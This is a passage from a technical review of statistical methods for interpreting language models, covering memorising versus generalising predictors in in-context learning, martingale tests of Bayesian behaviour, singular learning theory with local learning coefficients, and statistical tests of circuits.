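ln [w / (1 − w)] = γ × N^(1 − α) × ΔL − ln 2 × (K_M^β − K_G^β)

N is the number of training steps, and ΔL is how much lower the memorising predictor's average loss is on the training data. K_M and K_G are the complexities of the memorising and generalising predictors, measured by the compressed size of the code and data each one needs. The memorising predictor has to store every urn, so its complexity grows with the number of urns.

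The fitted parameters are α, β and γ. A higher α means additional training counts for less, β controls the effect of complexity, and γ scales the effect of loss. Early in training, the complexity term dominates and favours the generalising predictor. As N grows, the memorising predictor's lower loss outweighs its complexity, which explains why networks can generalise at first and memorise later.

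The researchers tested 72 combinations of setting, network width, prompt length and task size. For each, they trained 11 networks on between 4 and 4,096 tasks. They fitted the three parameters on 80% of the combinations of training time and number of tasks by minimising the KL divergence or, in regression, the squared error. They tested the fit on the other 20%.

The model matched the networks' predictions with an average R² of 0.97 in regression, an agreement of 0.92 in classification and a rank correlation of 0.97 for urns. These averages combine fitted and held-out conditions. The paper shows the held-out results in heat maps, where they look as good as the fitted ones, but does not report a separate average for them. The weight w also correlated at 0.98 to 0.99 with the relative distances, which the researchers had not used for fitting.

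It is harder to judge how much better the model fits than a sensible baseline. The only baseline in the heat maps always predicts the average of the wider task distribution, such as equal probabilities for all types of ball. It is used only to set the top of the colour scale for urns and classification. A fixed 50:50 average of the two predictors would be a harder baseline to beat. A rank correlation is also a poor measure of absolute fit, because it stays at 1 if every probability is too close to the middle but the order is right.

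The model needs only three parameters, which is better evidence for it. An earlier method fitted a separate weight for each condition. It would need over 900 parameters for many of the combinations, and it could not predict new conditions. The three-parameter model can predict them, and removing any of its parameters makes the fit worse.

In three of the classification combinations, however, the compressed sizes didn't explain why networks with few tasks memorised so readily, so the researchers multiplied the size of the generalising predictor's code by five, in effect adding a fourth parameter. With a constant learning rate, some networks also stopped short of the memorising predictor, although the formula implies that they should eventually reach it. All the fits used sequences from tasks seen in training, so they don't test how well the model describes a network's behaviour on new tasks.

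### Separating four algorithms

A single scale between two predictors is not enough when there are more than two candidates. *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* (Gibson, Cui and Reddy, 2026) measured the distance from small transformers to four predictors. The transformers learned to continue sequences from a fixed set of ten-state Markov chains, in which the next state depends only on the current one.

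The predictors either memorise the training chains or generalise from the sequence in the prompt. Each kind has one version that counts single states and another that counts neighbouring pairs. After the sequence A B A B A, the single-state counts slightly favour A as the next state, while the pair counts favour B because it has followed A every time.

Gibson and colleagues averaged the KL divergence over sequences from training chains and new chains, weighting the two groups equally. The new chains matter because a memorising predictor has to treat them as chains from training. On long sequences from training chains, the two predictors that use pairs approach the correct probabilities and become hard to tell apart.

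Early in training, nearly all the networks were closest to generalising from single counts. Networks trained on few chains then moved to memorising, at first using single counts and gradually using pairs. Those trained on many chains switched abruptly to generalising from pairs. Those trained on an intermediate number generalised from pairs for a while before drifting towards memorising. An earlier study had described the same phases. In this one, the networks' attention patterns changed along with their outputs.

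The divergences do not always distinguish between the candidate algorithms. With many chains, both single-count predictors give nearly equal probabilities to all ten states, so a network close to one is also close to the other. Researchers should therefore check how far apart the candidates are before interpreting the network's distance from each.

### Two posteriors

Wurgaft and colleagues call the weight w the posterior probability of the memorising predictor. Readers can easily confuse this with the researcher's posterior, the probability she assigns to each hypothesis about the network after seeing the data.

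In the urn example, the network's probability of 0.70 corresponds to w = 0.34. Suppose the researcher considers only two hypotheses, that the network always memorises or that it always generalises, and gives them even odds. The memorising predictor diverges from the network by 0.0110 nats, and the generalising predictor by 0.0025 nats. After 1,000 sampled answers to this prompt, she would expect a likelihood ratio of about 4,700 to 1 in favour of generalising. Her probability that the network always memorises would fall to about 0.0002, while w would still be 0.34.

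If she added the mixture with w = 0.34 as a third hypothesis, enough answers would make her almost certain of it. More data would change her beliefs without changing how the network combines the two strategies, so a w of 0.34 does not mean a 34% chance that the network memorises.

In the formula, w depends on training but not on the prompt. A fully Bayesian learner would also update w within the prompt, because the balls already drawn are evidence about whether the urn is familiar.

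### Choosing between nested classes of rules

*Bayesian Wind Tunnels for Model Selection* (Dalal, Misra and Parekh, 2026) tested whether transformers make this kind of update correctly. The prompts list inputs and outputs of a hidden function on the numbers 0 to 15. The function is equally likely to be a rotation, which adds the same number to every input and wraps from 15 back to 0, or to be drawn from all one-to-one functions. The 16 rotations are among the roughly 2 × 10¹³ one-to-one functions, so the two classes are nested.

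Suppose the function turns 3 into 5 and 9 into 11. Some rotation fits the first pair whatever the output is, so that pair is not evidence about the function's class. Given the first pair, a rotation must turn 9 into 11, whereas a random one-to-one function does so with probability 1/15. The Bayes factor is therefore 15, and the probability of a rotation rises from 0.5 to 0.94. A third matching pair raises it to 0.995. For each new input, these class probabilities determine how much probability the rotation's answer should get. The researchers could reverse that calculation to infer the class probability implied by the network's output.

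They also tested functions that swap numbers in pairs, so that applying the function twice returns the original number. In some versions, they replaced the numbers with arbitrary symbols whose meanings changed from prompt to prompt. For rotations, these prompts began with a key that gave the order of the symbols. The networks in the table have about 2.8 million parameters:

| Classes | Symbols | Average error in entropy (bits) | Average error in class probability |
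|---|---|---|---|
| Rotations or any one-to-one function | Numbers | 0.12 | 0.04 |
| Rotations or any one-to-one function | Changing symbols | 1.28 | 0.92 |
| Swaps or any one-to-one function | Numbers | 0.011 | 0.004 |
| Swaps or any one-to-one function | Changing symbols | 0.009 | 0.003 |
| Swaps or cycles of three (not nested) | Changing symbols | 0.076 | 0.001 |
| ax + b or any one-to-one function | Numbers | 1.11 | 0.87 |

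The networks came very close to Bayes' rule when they only had to recognise that an input had appeared before as an output. They failed on rotations with changing symbols, and a network with over 100 times as many parameters hardly did better (1.17 bits). With arbitrary symbols that kept their meanings, the error was only 0.009 bits. The networks also failed on functions of the form ax + b, even with ordinary numbers. So a network can choose correctly between some classes of rules and fail on others that look similar.

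Entropy, which measures how spread out a distribution is, is a weaker test than KL divergence because a network that gave a probability of 0.94 to the wrong answer could still have exactly the right entropy. Among the five commercial language models, now outdated, that Dalal and colleagues tested on swaps, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-4o had similar entropy errors (0.55 and 0.60 bits) but very different errors in class probability (0.50 and 0.18). These estimates are rough because they rely on either the five most probable tokens or 20 samples per question.

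The small networks were trained on the same mixture of functions used in the test, and Bayes' rule gives the lowest possible loss for that mixture. Their success shows what transformers can learn, but it is weaker evidence about what language models learn from ordinary text.

### Tests of exact Bayesian behaviour

Researchers can also test for Bayesian behaviour without specifying a prior. When the order of the examples doesn't matter, as with repeated coin flips, a Bayesian predictor has the martingale property. Its prediction for the next observation must equal its prediction for any later one:

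P(next observation = z | data) = P(k-th future observation = z | data)

If a predictor fills in missing observations with its own guesses, its prediction should not change on average. After three red balls and a blue one, the generalising predictor gives red a probability of 2/3. This rises to 5/7 if it then draws a red ball and falls to 4/7 if it draws a blue one, so the average is 2/3 × 5/7 + 1/3 × 4/7 = 2/3. A network that also started at 2/3 but gave 0.75 after a red ball and 0.60 after a blue one would have an average of 0.70, so its predictions would drift towards red without any new data.

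In *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024) applied this test to language models up to GPT-4. They gave each model a list of observations, let it continue the list many times, and compared the continuations with those of a Bayesian reference model. With 50 zeros and ones in the prompt, most models passed when they generated 25 more, but violations were more frequent when they generated 100. With numbers drawn from a normal distribution, all the models except GPT-3.5 clearly failed the main test. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 also failed on lists of patients with symptoms and diagnoses.

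A predictor that always predicted a probability of 0.5 would pass the martingale test without learning anything, so Falck and colleagues also checked whether uncertainty shrank as it should with more examples. It shrank too slowly in Llama-2-7B and GPT-3.5. They concluded that in-context learning is not Bayesian.

This conclusion is convincing for exact Bayesian behaviour, but failing the test does not show that a network is far from Bayesian. The mixture with w fixed at 0.34 also violates the martingale property, because its average prediction after one more draw is 0.7007 instead of 0.7000. A large enough simulation would detect this difference, although the predictions are hardly affected. Errors also build up over long continuations. If a network has a 1% chance of going wrong at each step, it has a 63% chance of doing so at least once in 100 steps. Falck and colleagues limited the length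 of the continuations for this reason.

Wurgaft and colleagues reply that whether in-context learning is Bayesian depends on the assumptions. The generalising predictor is optimal for the distribution that the training tasks were drawn from, although earlier studies called it non-Bayesian because it is not optimal for the training tasks themselves. Wurgaft and colleagues consider their networks approximately Bayesian, given a preference for simple solutions and inefficient use of training data. This is reasonable, but a researcher who chooses the assumptions after seeing the behaviour can make many kinds of behaviour look Bayesian. The martingale test is stricter because it applies regardless of the prior.

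Chlon and colleagues accept that language models are not exactly Bayesian and ask how much log-probability the violations cost. For zeros and ones, they compared Qwen2.5-7B with a Bayesian prediction that adds half a count to each symbol, and with a non-Bayesian one that uses the observed frequencies. They averaged the network's predictions over different orders of the examples and mixed 1% of equal probabilities into every prediction to avoid infinite divergences. Their results give the following shares of misfit removed, with the observed frequencies as the baseline:

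| Examples in the prompt | Divergence, Bayesian prediction (bits) | Divergence, observed frequencies (bits) | Misfit removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.011 | 0.145 | 92% |
| 16 | 0.015 | 0.022 | 32% |
| 64 | 0.009 | 0.011 | 18% |
| 256 | 0.002 | 0.002 | about 0% |

The Bayesian prediction fits well in every row, but only the short prompts clearly distinguish it from simple counting. With 256 examples, the observed frequencies fit equally well, so a close match there does not favour Bayesian updating over counting. Adding one to each count fits nearly as well as the Bayesian prediction, with a divergence of 0.028 bits after four examples. That rule is Bayesian updating with a uniform prior, so on this task counting with a small starting count is the same procedure as Bayesian updating.

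The order of the examples seems to account for much of the remaining misfit. With 256 examples in a single order, the divergence was 0.020 bits, about ten times the averaged figure, although Chlon and colleagues measured it in the opposite direction. Their results are compatible with those of Falck and colleagues, who tested other language models and let them continue from their own outputs. A network can predict the next observation almost as well as Bayes' rule and still drift when it generates a long sequence.

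## Treating the network itself as the statistical model

The statistical models so far have described a language model's outputs with a few parameters, such as the two in the mechanism model for the cue example. The language model's own weights don't add to the penalty, because training had fixed them before the researcher collected any answers. If she counted them anyway, the BIC penalty for a network with a billion weights would be about 5.3 billion for 200 answers, while a model that treats each answer as a coin flip has a misfit of only 277.

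A network can often learn a task in more than one way, for instance by memorising the training examples or by finding a general rule. To study why training leads to one solution rather than another, some researchers treat the network itself as the statistical model, with its weights as free parameters and its training data as the observations. Counting weights is misleading here too, because many settings of the weights produce exactly the same predictions.

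### Why the bell curve fails

The Laplace approximation behind BIC replaces the likelihood with a bell curve, which works for regular models but not for singular ones. A model is singular if different parameter values give the same predictions, or if some small changes to the best values have no effect on the predictions to a first approximation. *A Widely Applicable Bayesian Information Criterion* (Watanabe, 2012) lists neural networks, mixtures and hidden Markov models as examples. The earlier model in which a rule starts after k examples is also singular.

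A very small network shows the problem:

y = abx + noise

The first weight multiplies the input x by a, and the second multiplies the result by b. Suppose x has no effect on y, so the true product ab is zero. The best settings are then all those with a = 0 or b = 0, which form a cross instead of a point. At a = 1 and b = 0, for example, changing a doesn't affect the predictions. The Laplace approximation calculates the width of its bell curve from the curvature at the best setting. At every point of the cross, the curvature is zero in at least one direction, so the formula gives an infinite width.

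Measuring how much of the parameter space fits the data well gives a better penalty. If x and the noise both have a variance of 1, n observations rule out products much larger in size than 1/√n, which is 0.032 for 1,000 observations. With a and b spread evenly between −1 and 1, about 14% of pairs have a product within 0.032 of zero. In a regular model where a and b are the effects of two separate inputs, both would have to be within 0.032 of their true values, and only 0.1% of pairs are. The product model should therefore have a much smaller penalty, although both models have two parameters.

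### Watanabe's expansion

Singular learning theory, which Watanabe developed using algebraic geometry, gives a general formula for this penalty:

−ln(marginal likelihood) ≈ n × L(w₀) + λ × ln n − (m − 1) × ln ln n

L(w₀) is the average training loss at w₀, the weights whose predictions are closest to the true distribution. The learning coefficient λ measures how quickly the share of well-fitting weights shrinks as the sample size n grows, and the multiplicity m contributes a smaller correction. The omitted terms do not grow with n. In a regular model with d parameters, λ is d/2 and m is 1, which gives half the usual BIC.

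For the product model, the expected loss exceeds its minimum by a²b²/2. When the excess loss is a product of powers, λ is 1 divided by the highest power, and m is the number of parameters with that power. Here both powers are 2, so λ is 1/2 and m is 2. For other functions, mathematicians first change coordinates to reach a product of powers, then correct for how the change stretches the space. In one of Watanabe's examples, a network with three parameters has a λ of 3/4, compared with the 3/2 used in BIC.

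With 1,000 observations, the penalty for the product model is 6.91/2 − 1.93, or about 1.5, while BIC's is 6.9. Both figures leave out constant terms, which matter when the penalties are this small. *Noise-Debiased Thermodynamic Variance for Local Learning Coefficient Probes* (Cai, 2026) gives an exact integral that we can use as a check. With standard normal priors on a and b, and ignoring random variation in the data, the exact penalty is 2.2. For the regular model, which has two separate effects, it is 6.9, so BIC is almost exactly right there. Against a baseline in which x has no effect, BIC's penalty amounts to odds of 1,000 to 1 against the product model, while the exact penalty amounts to about 9 to 1.

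The learning coefficient and multiplicity also depend on the true distribution. If the true product were 0.5, the best settings would form a smooth curve, the multiplicity m would be 1 and the formula would give a penalty of 3.5. The researcher doesn't know the true distribution, and even if they did, the two values would be hard to calculate. Imai (2019), in *Estimating Real Log Canonical Thresholds*, notes that mathematicians know few learning coefficients exactly. *Upper Bounds for Local Learning Coefficients of Three-Layer Neural Networks* (2026) gives only upper bounds for some three-layer networks.

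The theory also assumes independent observations. The words in a text are not independent, so for a language model the observations would have to be whole sequences. Watanabe's proof requires another condition, which can fail when a model is singular and also cannot represent the true distribution exactly. A language model trained on ordinary text probably has both properties.

### WAIC and WBIC

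Two criteria avoid having to know λ. They extend AIC and BIC to singular models, and like the originals they estimate different quantities.

WAIC, the widely applicable information criterion, estimates how well the model predicts new data when its predictions average over the posterior. On the scale used for AIC,

WAIC = −2 × (log-probability of the data under the averaged predictions) + 2V

The researcher computes V by taking the variance of each observation's log-probability across the posterior and summing these variances. V replaces the parameter count, and a weight that does not affect the predictions adds nothing to it. WAIC estimates the same quantity as the leave-one-out score of Vehtari and colleagues.

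WBIC, the widely applicable Bayesian information criterion, estimates the negative log marginal likelihood. The researcher raises the likelihood to the power 1/ln n, which makes 1,000 observations count as about 145, then samples parameter values from this flattened posterior and averages their total loss on the full data. This average exceeds the loss at w₀ by about λ × ln n, so a single sampling run is enough to estimate the main penalty.

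*On the overestimation of widely applicable Bayesian information criterion* (2019) points out that the expected value of WBIC lacks the ln ln n term, so it is too high when m is above 1. In the product model with 1,000 observations, the WBIC penalty is about 2.4, close to the exact value of 2.2.

Watanabe tested WBIC on a larger version of the product model, with six inputs, six outputs and a hidden layer of one to six units. The true process needed three hidden units. In each of 100 data sets with 500 observations, WBIC chose three. He also estimated λ from the average loss at two different powers of the likelihood:

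| Hidden units | Weights | BIC's value for λ (half the weights) | True λ | Estimated λ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 36 | 18 | 13.5 | 13.44 |
| 4 | 48 | 24 | 15 | 14.69 |
| 5 | 60 | 30 | 16 | 15.74 |
| 6 | 72 | 36 | 17 | 16.53 |

The fourth hidden unit would add 37 to BIC's penalty, but it raised WBIC by only 6.8 on average. The estimates of λ are good, but they come from a model with at most 72 weights and a known answer.

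### The local learning coefficient

Sampling the whole posterior of a large network is not feasible, so researchers usually study the region around one trained set of weights, w*. The local learning coefficient (LLC) is the value of λ for that region, and it acts as half an effective parameter count. A direction in which the loss rises with the square of the distance from w* adds 1/2, one in which it rises with the fourth power adds 1/4, and one in which it stays constant adds nothing.

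The usual estimate is

LLC ≈ nβ × (average loss of nearby weights − loss at w*)

where β is the power to which the researcher raises the likelihood. If nβ is 1,000 and the nearby weights have an average loss 0.02 higher than the trained ones, the estimate is 20. To find nearby weights, the researcher starts at w* and repeatedly takes a small step down the loss gradient, adds random noise and pulls the weights slightly back towards w*. This method is called stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD).

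LLCs are useful for comparing solutions within one network. According to *Patterning* (2026), when two solutions have equal loss, the posterior favours the one with the lower LLC. If the losses differ, which one it favours can change as the sample grows.

### From ridge regression to memorisation

In *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers*, Carroll, Hoogland and colleagues (2025) used this changing preference to explain why some networks switch solutions during training. They trained transformers with 2.65 million weights on sequences of 16 noisy examples, each sequence generated by one of M linear equations. The two solutions are the memorising predictor and the generalising predictor (ridge regression) from the regression setting of Wurgaft and colleagues.

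The fully trained networks behaved like the memorising predictor with up to 128 equations and like ridge regression with 362 or more. With 16 to 128 equations, the networks first moved towards ridge regression and then switched to memorisation.

Watanabe's expansion suggests why. If the smaller terms cancel,

ln(posterior odds for ridge) ≈ (λ of memorising − λ of ridge) × ln n − n × (loss of ridge − loss of memorising)

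Suppose the memorising solution has a λ that is 50 higher than ridge regression's and an average loss that is 0.01 lower. Ridge regression has the higher posterior probability until n reaches about 55,000, because memorising's advantage in loss grows with n and its complexity penalty grows only with ln n. If the difference in loss is 0.001, the switch comes at about 670,000. Adding equations delays the switch, because it makes ridge regression nearly as accurate as memorising and should also make memorising more complex.

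Carroll and colleagues checked these two trends. The loss gap between the ideal predictors shrank as M increased. The estimated LLC of the memorising networks rose with M and passed that of the ridge networks at about the point where the temporary ridge phase first appeared. Above 32 equations it levelled off, which they had not expected. They suggest that these networks may only partly match the memorising predictor.

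This is reasonable but qualitative support for a trade-off between loss and complexity. The researchers did not predict the training step at which a network would switch. They also measured the LLC only in fully trained networks, so the value for ridge regression comes from networks trained on many equations, not from the temporary ridge phase. Wurgaft and colleagues explained the same kind of switch with a different measure of complexity, the compressed size of each predictor, so the results don't show that the LLC is the right measure.

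### How reliable the estimates are

The estimate can change with each of the sampler's settings, including nβ and step size. According to *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (2026), a high nβ keeps the weights close to w* and reduces bias, but it also slows the sampler and makes the estimate noisier. With a low nβ, the weights may move into the region of another solution. *From Global to Local* (2025) compared samplers on individual attention heads and found that standard SGLD could give plausible but wrong values without warning. A version that adapts its step size to each weight was more stable and failed visibly when the steps were too large.

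Even with perfect sampling, the estimate can be far from its limit. For a product of two weights, Cai shows that the gap shrinks only logarithmically as nβ grows. When nβ is 10,000, the estimate is 0.43, while the limit is 0.5. With a search region of the same width, nβ would have to be about 10⁴¹ for the estimate to reach 0.49.

A network that is still training has not settled at a minimum, so the researcher also has to choose which loss to subtract. Cai compared three choices in small image classifiers. After one pass through the data, the average estimates were −3,161, 235 and 4,323. The first is negative because the weights were still improving and the sampler reached nearby weights with lower loss. The choice also affected the direction of change, since the first estimate rose between passes 40 and 100 while the other two fell.

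The most detailed test on language models is in Ji, Wang and Sun (2026), *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale*. They studied Pythia-1B, an open model with about a billion weights, on the task of closing nested brackets. They estimated coefficients for each of its 144 components (attention heads and feed-forward blocks) and compared them with the effect of removing that component's output.

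Under standard settings, SGLD moved each weight by several times its typical size and changed the model's predictions, so the estimates were not local. A pull toward the original weights strong enough to prevent this left the loss with almost no influence on the samples. Ji and colleagues therefore restricted their main measurements to weights that preserved the predictions. In that region the loss was nearly quadratic, and higher-order terms made up about 0.03% of the estimate. The estimate also kept growing as they multiplied the loss by larger factors, without converging to one value of λ. At this scale, the estimate seems to measure curvature at a chosen resolution more than the coefficient in Watanabe's formula.

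Rankings of components by LLC are more stable than the LLC estimates themselves. In a separate run of standard SGLD, averaging only the later samples nearly doubled the typical estimate but barely changed the ranking (the correlation between the two rankings was 0.994). This supports comparing components under identical settings, but it doesn't show that the ranking is correct, since both versions share the same sampler and the loss was usually still rising when sampling stopped. With another sampler, the ranking by LLC had a correlation of 0.64 with the ranking by how much removing each component affected the bracket task. The correlation fell to 0.16 on brackets in natural text, where the researchers had not identified the relevant components.

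### Training is not Bayesian sampling

Watanabe's formula describes a Bayesian posterior, but developers train networks by gradient descent, which follows one path through the weights and may never visit the region where the posterior is concentrated. *Math for AI safety* (2026) calls it a central open question whether the theory predicts the solutions gradient descent reaches.

Carroll and colleagues accept that gradient descent differs from Bayesian inference. They propose that a similar, still unknown principle governs training, with the number of training steps in place of the sample size. Their results contain a possible counterexample. With a finite number of equations, memorising always has a slightly lower loss, so the posterior must eventually favour it. Yet networks trained on 362 or more equations kept using ridge regression throughout training. Too little training or too small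 a network could explain this, but so could the difference between the two methods.

A more modest reply is that the shape of the loss around the trained weights is a property of the network, regardless of how training reached those weights. An LLC can then describe a solution without explaining why training found it. That use still depends on a reliable estimate of the LLC, but it doesn't require gradient descent to be Bayesian.

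### Marginal likelihood and generalisation

Lotfi and colleagues (2022), in *Bayesian Model Selection, the Marginal Likelihood, and Generalization*, object to using the marginal likelihood to choose between networks. They argue that it is only loosely related to how well a trained network generalises, and show that marginal likelihood and generalisation can be negatively correlated across architectures.

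One reason is that the marginal likelihood also counts a model's early predictions. A flexible network may make poor early predictions and still predict very well after training.

Watanabe had separated the two goals ten years earlier, calling the marginal likelihood and the loss on new data "different criteria", with WBIC for the first and WAIC for the second. This distinction answers the objection for a researcher who wants to know which solution a Bayesian posterior would favour, but not for one who uses a high marginal likelihood as evidence that a network will generalise. The simplest way to find out which of two trained networks predicts new text better is to test both on text that neither has seen.

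## From a better-fitting model to a mechanism inside the network

The mechanism model in the cue example describes a network's answers, but the researcher's suspicion was about how the network arrives at them. To get from one to the other, she needs an argument such as this:

1. The mechanism model explains the answers better than the baseline does.
2. No other plausible account explains them as well.
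3. If a procedure is the best account of a network's answers to the tested prompts, the network uses that procedure to compute them.
4. Therefore, the network has learned the procedure.

Statistical comparison can show which statistical model better fits the language model's answers. It can also rule out rival models, but only those the researcher thinks of and fits. Showing how the network computes its answers requires other evidence.

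### A better fit and the remaining rivals

Suppose the researcher repeats the cue experiment with 2,000 new prompts, adds the cue to a random half of them, and again finds rates of 62% and 48%. The likelihood-ratio statistic is now 39.7, and BIC favours the mechanism model by 32. The single-rate baseline is no longer credible, and the common phrase can't explain the difference unless the cue itself contains it.

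Another possible explanation is that the network repeats an answer it has just read, since the cue is a remark that favours answer A and so probably mentions A. To test this, the researcher could add a remark that mentions A but argues against it. The network should then choose A less often if it follows the remark's meaning, and more often if it repeats recent words.

Changing the conditions in this way is often more informative than comparing fits under one set of conditions. *Emergent Bayesian Behaviour and Optimal Cue Combination in LLMs* measures how answers shift when the conditions change, rather than treating a good fit in fixed conditions as evidence of Bayesian behaviour. A Bayesian observer, for example, estimates a length by averaging a measurement and a prior expectation, each weighted by its precision. If the measurement is three times as precise as the prior, its weight is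 0.75. If noise makes the two equally precise, its weight falls to 0.5. A rule that always uses 0.75 would fit the first condition perfectly but fail in the second.

*Belief or Circuitry?* (2026) also looks for a pattern that only one account predicts. It tests whether language models learn the structure of a graph from their context by accumulating evidence or by copying recent tokens. In the evidence model, the log-odds of a structure start at a negative value b, and N tokens of context add γN^(1 − α). The language model adopts the structure when the total reaches zero. With α = 0.5, doubling b quadruples the context needed. The paper proposes that more complex structures start with a lower b and so need more context, and claims that copying can't produce this pattern. But a network that copies might also need more context for a complex structure if that structure has more connections to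 observe, so the claim depends on what kind of copying the rival model allows.

### A lookup table and a rule

Even a perfect fit does not establish the third premise. Suppose a network correctly answers 500 sums of two-digit numbers. It might be applying a rule, adding digits and carrying, or it might have memorised a table of all 8,100 such sums. If the chance of error is 1% per sum under both explanations, the probability of the 500 correct answers is 0.0066 under both, so the likelihood ratio is exactly 1. It would still be 1 if the researcher tested every sum in the table.

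A penalty for parameters can't decide between the rule and the table here, because both fix every answer before the test and so neither has any free parameters. Penalizing the table anyway would only reflect how the researcher wrote it down. It would not be evidence about the network, which might have room for the whole table. If the researcher had instead fitted the table to the network's answers, the table would have 8,100 free parameters, and BIC would strongly favor the rule.

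A researcher can test the two accounts against each other with a prompt on which their predictions differ, such as 347 + 585, which is not in the table. If a model using the table guesses evenly among 1,000 numbers, the probability of a correct answer is 0.99 under the rule and 0.001 under the table, a ratio of 990. A defender of the table could add all sums of two three-digit numbers, which would take another 810,000 entries. Sums of two 20-digit numbers would need about 8 × 10³⁹ entries, far more than any network can store, so success on those sums would rule out a complete table.

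Failure on 20-digit sums would be harder to interpret. *Anthropocentric Bias in Language Model Evaluation* (Millière and Rathkopf, 2024) uses the term "auxiliary factors" for causes of failure that have nothing to do with the ability being tested. For example, language models often do worse when asked which of two sentences is more grammatical than when researchers compare the probabilities they give each sentence, because the question also requires the ability to make explicit judgments. Similarly, a network might have a general rule for addition but fail to keep track of digit positions in a long number.

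A network can also contain both a table of memorised answers and a general rule. Millière and Rathkopf describe research on small transformers that learned modular addition, in which numbers wrap around as on a clock. A general circuit formed while memorised answers still interfered with it, and performance on new sums improved once further training removed those answers. During that period, the network's test answers would have made it seem more like a table than it was.

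Different procedures can give the same output for every possible prompt. For example, a program can average ten numbers by adding them and then dividing by ten, or by dividing each by ten and then adding the results. Apart from rounding errors, both methods always give the same answer, so only evidence about the program's internal steps could show which one it uses.

*Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs* (2026) applies this point to decisions. In Bayesian theory, an agent forms beliefs from evidence, uses them to work out the expected value of each option, and picks the best one. Different beliefs can lead to the same choice. For example, if a doctor should order a test whenever the probability of disease is above 20%, beliefs of 30% and 90% produce the same decision. A language model could therefore make the right choices without having the right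 beliefs, or have the right beliefs and still choose badly.

### Prior odds for people and language models

When two accounts predict the same answers, the Bayes factor between them is 1, so the posterior odds equal the prior odds. The researcher's conclusion then depends entirely on what she believed before the test.

*A Bayesian epistemology for LLM evaluation*, a paper at the 2026 machine-learning conference ICML, argues that behavioural evidence is weaker for language models than for people. We know from decades of psychology, neuroscience and evolutionary biology which strategies people are likely to use, but we know much less about the strategies that language models learn.

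In the addition example, we might put the odds at 1,000 to 1 that a person adds rather than recalls 8,100 memorised sums. For a language model whose training text contained millions of sums, even odds might be reasonable. If both then answer 500 sums correctly, neither set of odds changes. We would still be 99.9% sure that the person adds and 50% sure that the language model does, although they gave the same answers.

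The argument also applies to auxiliary factors. Psychologists know roughly how inattention or limited working memory affects a test, and can allow for them. Researchers know less about how prompt formatting, tokenization, and training data affect a language model's results. Suppose people with some ability fail a test 5% of the time and people without it fail 95% of the time, so a failure is 19 to 1 evidence against the ability. If a language model also has a 50% chance of failing because of the prompt's format, regardless of its ability, the same failure is only about 1.9 to 1 evidence.

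The paper concludes that studying a network's internals can separate hypotheses that behaviour can't. This is convincing when the hypotheses predict the same behaviour on every prompt a researcher can think of, but less so when their predictions differ on some prompts, because language models are in some ways easier to test than people. A researcher can give a network thousands of prompts, start each conversation afresh, and change one word at a time. She may also know exactly what data a small network was trained on, which gives her much better prior knowledge than she would have about a commercial language model.

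### The case for behavioural models

Smolin and Wilder defend models of behaviour on different grounds. They ask whether attributing a belief to a language model helps an observer predict what it will do next. This doesn't require the third premise.

They predicted some of a language model's answers from others, and also tested whether their model of belief carried over to new kinds of questions and new subjects. The subjects were screening for kidney disease, the social deduction game Werewolf, and forecasts of social science experiments. Each language model faced the same decisions framed in three ways, with a probability threshold, with how bad each kind of error was, or with the terms of a bet. A threshold of one third, for example, is equivalent to a missed case being twice as bad as a false alarm, or to a bet that wins two points or loses one.

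They fitted the statistical model to two framings in two subjects, then predicted decisions in the remaining framing and subject. For the most capable language models, the predictions ranked decisions almost perfectly and explained roughly 60% to 80% of the variance. The predictions were much less accurate for weaker language models. Using several thresholds also reduces the problem that many beliefs lead to the same choice. A language model that orders a test at a threshold of 10% but not at 20% acts as if its belief lies between the two.

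Smolin and Wilder also tried adding a second hidden number and, separately, allowing more flexible curves between belief and action. Neither change detectably improved the predictions.

They argue that a behavioural model complements research on internals because it specifies the behaviour that research should explain. They also accept that a sceptic could agree with all their results and still deny that language models have beliefs. Their model would be enough for a hospital that wants to know how a language model will respond when the consequences of a missed case become more serious. A developer who wants to change the language model's belief by editing its weights would need to know whether the network stores that belief and, if so, where.

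### Testing a circuit

*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) distinguishes evidence about what a language model does, what information its activations (internal values) contain, and whether the network uses that information. It considers the last kind the strongest for claims about cognition, but finds that most studies rely on behaviour alone.

One way to test whether a network uses particular components is to remove them. In *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024) used this idea to build an early set of statistical tests for circuits. They treat a network as a graph of attention heads and feed-forward layers joined by connections, and a circuit as a subset of those connections. To run a circuit on its own, they replace the signals on all other connections with zeros or with signals from an altered prompt. For a prompt about a war that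 lasted "from the year 1973 to the year 19", the altered version changes 1973 to 1901. The sentence keeps its form, but the next two digits no longer have to be above 73.

An ideal circuit should have three properties, each with its own test:

- **Preservation:** The circuit does the task as well as the whole network. The null hypothesis is that each outscores the other on about half of the inputs, within ten percentage points.
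- **Localisation:** The rest of the network can't do the task. The null hypothesis is that, once the circuit is gone, the remaining network's scores are independent of the original network's scores.
- **Minimality:** Every connection matters. The test adds random paths to the circuit and measures how much the score changes when one of their connections is removed. A connection in the circuit should matter more than 90% of these.

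In all three tests the null hypothesis describes a good circuit, so a circuit passes if the test does not reject it.

Shi and colleagues tested four circuits that earlier researchers had found in trained transformers, and two that a compiler had built into networks. The induction circuit continues a repeated sequence, for example by completing "Durs" with "ley" after "Dursley" has appeared. The indirect-object circuit completes "When Mary and John went for a walk, John gave an apple to" with "Mary". The greater-than circuit completes the sentence about the war, and the docstring circuit predicts the next variable name in the documentation of a Python function.

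| Circuit | Inputs on which it outscored the network | Preservation | Localisation | Minimality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two compiled circuits | None (identical scores) | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Induction | 3% | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Indirect object | 24% | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Greater-than | 7% | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Docstring | 10% | Fail | Fail | Unclear |

The main text classifies the docstring circuit as minimal, but an appendix reports that fewer than half of its connections were distinguishable from the random ones. The greater-than circuit kept its performance when about half of its connections were removed, as did the indirect-object circuit when about 20% were removed.

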